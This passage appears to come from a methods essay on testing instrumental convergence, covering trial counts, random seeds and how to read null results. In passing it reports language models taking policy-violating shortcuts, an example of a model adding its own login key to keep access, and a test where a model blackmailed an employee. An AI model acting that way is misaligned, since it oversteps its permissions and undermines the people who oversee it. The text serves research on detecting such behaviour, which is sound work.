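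A rewording should keep the facts and rules the same. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated their blocked-procedure variant with two Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18. Such reminders change what the model attends to, so they may well lower the rate of denial. A lower rate wouldn't count against an instrumental explanation if the remaining cases still occurred mainly where denial was useful.

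### What would count against it

Suppose the agents with an independent reward could each gain three units by blocking. They know how to block, and tests show that they can predict the gain, but they block no more often than when blocking would gain them nothing. This result would refute the claim that these agents deny B food for instrumental reasons in this environment. It would also be a failed prediction of the instrumental convergence thesis, but it wouldn't refute the thesis, which concerns a tendency across many agents and goals.

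If A blocks equally often in all six conditions and the audit was sound, a learned preference for blocking is the better explanation. The experimenter should confirm that A can tell when blocking is useless. The earlier tests can then be repeated with a higher penalty or, for a language model, with its memory wiped.

Many agents will probably fall between these cases. An agent that blocks in 90% of episodes when blocking is useful and 40% when it's useless seems either to have both motives or to be bad at telling the conditions apart. It's better to report both rates than to assign such an agent to one category.

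A null result, in which agents hardly ever deny anything, is harder to interpret. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven language models administer a Linux computer and looked for power-seeking, such as acquiring more resources or access than a task needed. After correction for the judge models' errors, the rates ranged from 0 to about 5%. In a separate condition, prompts explicitly called for power-seeking, and the judges detected it every time. This makes the low rates more informative because it shows that the judges recognise blatant power-seeking, though they might still miss subtler cases.

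The control also doesn't show that power-seeking would have helped the models. Azarm and colleagues describe power-seeking as instrumentally advantageous but strictly orthogonal to the assigned goal. In one of their examples, a model configuring remote logins could add its own key to keep access. An agent that cares only about the job has no reason to add the key if it can finish equally well without it. In a denial experiment, researchers should therefore first use a scripted agent to show that blocking improves A's own result. Even then, a null result could mean that the model didn't think of blocking, thought of it and refused, or recognised the test.

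### How many trials

A rate of zero in a small experiment allows a surprisingly high true rate. If an agent never blocks in n independent trials, the highest true rate compatible with this, at one-sided 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For Kanchi's conditions with 52 episodes and no observed interference, the 95% upper confidence bound on the interference rate is 5.6%, or about one episode in 18. At the same confidence level, ruling out a rate of 10% takes 29 trials without a single event, and ruling out 1% takes 299.

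Comparing two rates takes more trials than many experiments use. An experimenter needs about 62 trials per condition to have an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting the difference between true rates of 30% and 10% with a two-sided test at the 5% level. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, requires closer to 70.

A positive result requires several comparisons to succeed together, which protects against false positives but makes real effects easier to miss. If five independent comparisons each have 80% power, all five succeed only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. For an 80% chance that all succeed, each needs about 96% power, which raises the number of trials required from 62 to about 105. Large effects need far fewer trials, and seven per condition are enough to distinguish a 90% rate from a 10% rate with 80% power. It's therefore worth making denial clearly useful in one condition and clearly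 useless in the others, instead of testing small differences in supply.

### What counts as one trial

In reinforcement learning, the relevant trial is usually a whole training run. Watching one frozen agent for 1,000 episodes can measure that agent's blocking rate precisely, but another agent trained on the same reward from different random starting weights might never discover the gate. The evidence for claims about what a reward produces therefore depends on the number of independently trained agents. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) relates the risk of statistical errors to the number of seeds, the numbers that initialize each run's random choices. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), by the same authors, also measures sample size in seeds.

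*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings apart from the random seed. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed with p = 0.0016. If the test's assumptions had held, a difference that large should have occurred in about one of every 600 splits. An experimenter who had changed the reward between the groups would have attributed the difference to the reward. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), comparing average scores from five runs per task on a set of Atari games made a meaningless change look beneficial about half the time.

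Agents that train together also count as one run, because each learns from the others' behaviour. Twelve agents from a single session in the common-pool apple game are closer to one observation than to twelve. In the protocol, each of the 20 agents has its own run and a frozen rival, so there are 20 observations per reward. If all 20 independently rewarded agents show the full pattern, the experimenter can be 95% confident that at least 86% of agents trained this way would show it. If 15 do, the experimenter can still conclude that most would.

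The survey also describes the interquartile mean, a popular way to reduce the influence of unusual runs by discarding the top and bottom quarter before averaging. Using it here would be a mistake. If four of 20 agents learned to shut the gate, their deprivation scores would all be in the top quarter, so the average would leave out every agent that denied anything.

Language models have a different problem at temperature 0, the setting Kanchi used for most models. A model at this setting nearly always picks its most likely next word, so repeating the same start mostly produces the same episode. The variation came from the seeds, which determined the task instance, which agent started behind and which acted first. Kanchi therefore treats the 52 episodes as distinct trajectories rather than as repeated draws from one condition, and the 5.6% bound applies to the kinds of situation the seeds could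 produce.

A standard formula shows how much repetition matters. If an experimenter runs each situation m times, N runs are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the share of the variation that comes from the situation. With ten situations, 30 runs of each and ρ = 0.9, the 300 runs are worth about 11. If the model never denies its rival anything, the experimenter can rule out rates above 24%, not above 1%. Running more copies of the same ten situations would hardly help, but writing new ones would.

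Tasks within one conversation aren't independent either. Azarm and colleagues ran 2,800 tasks, but they put ten in each conversation, and the model could refer back to earlier ones. Each model therefore had about ten conversations per condition. If none of the ten contained power-seeking, it could still occur in as many as 26% of conversations.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues accounted for this kind of dependence. Two Gemini models took shortcuts 14.8 percentage points more often than the other eight models. Treating every run as independent would give a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 19 points for this difference. They instead recalculated the difference many times with whole tasks drawn at random, which gave an interval of 5.2 to 26.6 points. Three of the seven tasks accounted for most of the shortcuts, so a different set of tasks could have produced quite a different gap.

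The plan should also include rules for handling failed runs. During Kanchi's experiments, an expired login and a network outage interrupted 50 episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the software deleted the partial logs before retrying. Forty-four of these episodes ran cleanly on the retry, but nobody can tell whether the agent had already interfered in a deleted attempt. Kanchi now keeps the logs of failed attempts.

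### A dispute about a chess program

Even with enough trials, people may disagree about what an experiment has to show. In one online discussion, a writer offered $100 for an example of instrumental convergence that was surprising, natural and reproducible. The winning entry was a version of the chess program Stockfish altered to value moving its king up the board. It advanced the king immediately when it searched only a few moves ahead, but when it searched further, it mostly attacked the opponent first and advanced the king late in the game, when that was safer.

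The attack appears only when the program searches far enough ahead to find its benefit, as expected of instrumental behaviour, but the program fails the reward audit. Its designer believed he had removed every other value except that of checkmate, which still counted as infinitely good. A deeper search also finds more checkmates, so a program rewarded for winning would attack more at greater depth too.

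Another participant proposed removing the value of checkmate, since a captured king can't advance anyway. This would make the program a useful test, because checkmating the opponent ends the game. A program whose only goal is to advance its king should disarm the opponent but delay checkmate until the king has gone as far as it can, while a program that still has winning as a goal should take the first checkmate it finds.

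The participants also argued about the conditions of the offer. Someone suggested the hide-and-seek agents, but the writer wanted more than an unexpected result of reinforcement learning. He also rejected conquest in the strategy game Civilization because it is an intended way to win. Others objected to the demand for surprise, arguing that a theory should pass its most ordinary tests first and that almost any behaviour stops being surprising once people understand how it arose.

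The objectors seem right that surprise is a poor standard, since it depends on what the observer already knows. An agreed table of predictions is better, because an unsurprising result can still rule out the alternatives. The protocol does have a parallel to the writer's rejection of Civilization, though, because defeating a rival isn't evidence of an instrumental motive if the agent is directly rewarded for doing so.

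One participant guessed that two StarCraft programs rewarded for gathering resources would start fighting for control of the map. If they did, that would repeat the result from Gathering on a larger scale, and the other conditions would still be needed to show whether the programs fought for the sake of the resources.

### Environments built to produce the result

The writer who offered the bounty said he could easily build a small grid world to demonstrate instrumental convergence, but it wouldn't impress an outsider. Summerfield and colleagues raise a similar worry about language models. In a well-known test, a model blackmailed an employee, but the scenario had closed off other ways to reach the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The result shows that the model can produce such behaviour, but is little evidence of how often it would do so elsewhere.

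The objection is right about the first condition in the protocol, where the experimenter builds a patch in which blocking gains A three units, trains A to gather food, and finds that A blocks. But in other conditions blocking looks much the same and loses A a unit, and nothing in the design ensures that A will tell these conditions from the first when the good is one it never trained on. Agents could easily fail this test, as the keys-and-chests agent did. A sceptic could make it harder by choosing the new goods and layouts after the experimenter has frozen the agents.

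The protocol can show that agents deny resources when denial is useful, but no choice of conditions can show how often denial is useful outside the laboratory, or how often there is an easier way to succeed.

### Whether training paid for everything

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raised the return, so another objection is that a trained agent's denial was always reinforced and calling it instrumental adds nothing. Training did reinforce shutting the gate on the apple patch, because that raised the return there, but it never reinforced shutting the gate to get water. If A shuts the gate to get water, the objector has to say that training reinforced a general ability to find what helps with a goal, and that this ability produced the denial, which is nearly the same as the instrumental explanation.

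One version of the objection holds that agents repeat what training reinforced, in situations that resemble training. This predicts that A will deny B apples and wood, and that A's behaviour with new goods will depend on how closely they resemble the old ones. To test this, the experimenter can make a good that B ignores look like an apple, and a good that B takes look like a shell. An agent guided by resemblance would shut the gate for the apple-like good and leave it open for the shell-like one. An instrumental agent that had seen how B responds to each good would do the opposite.
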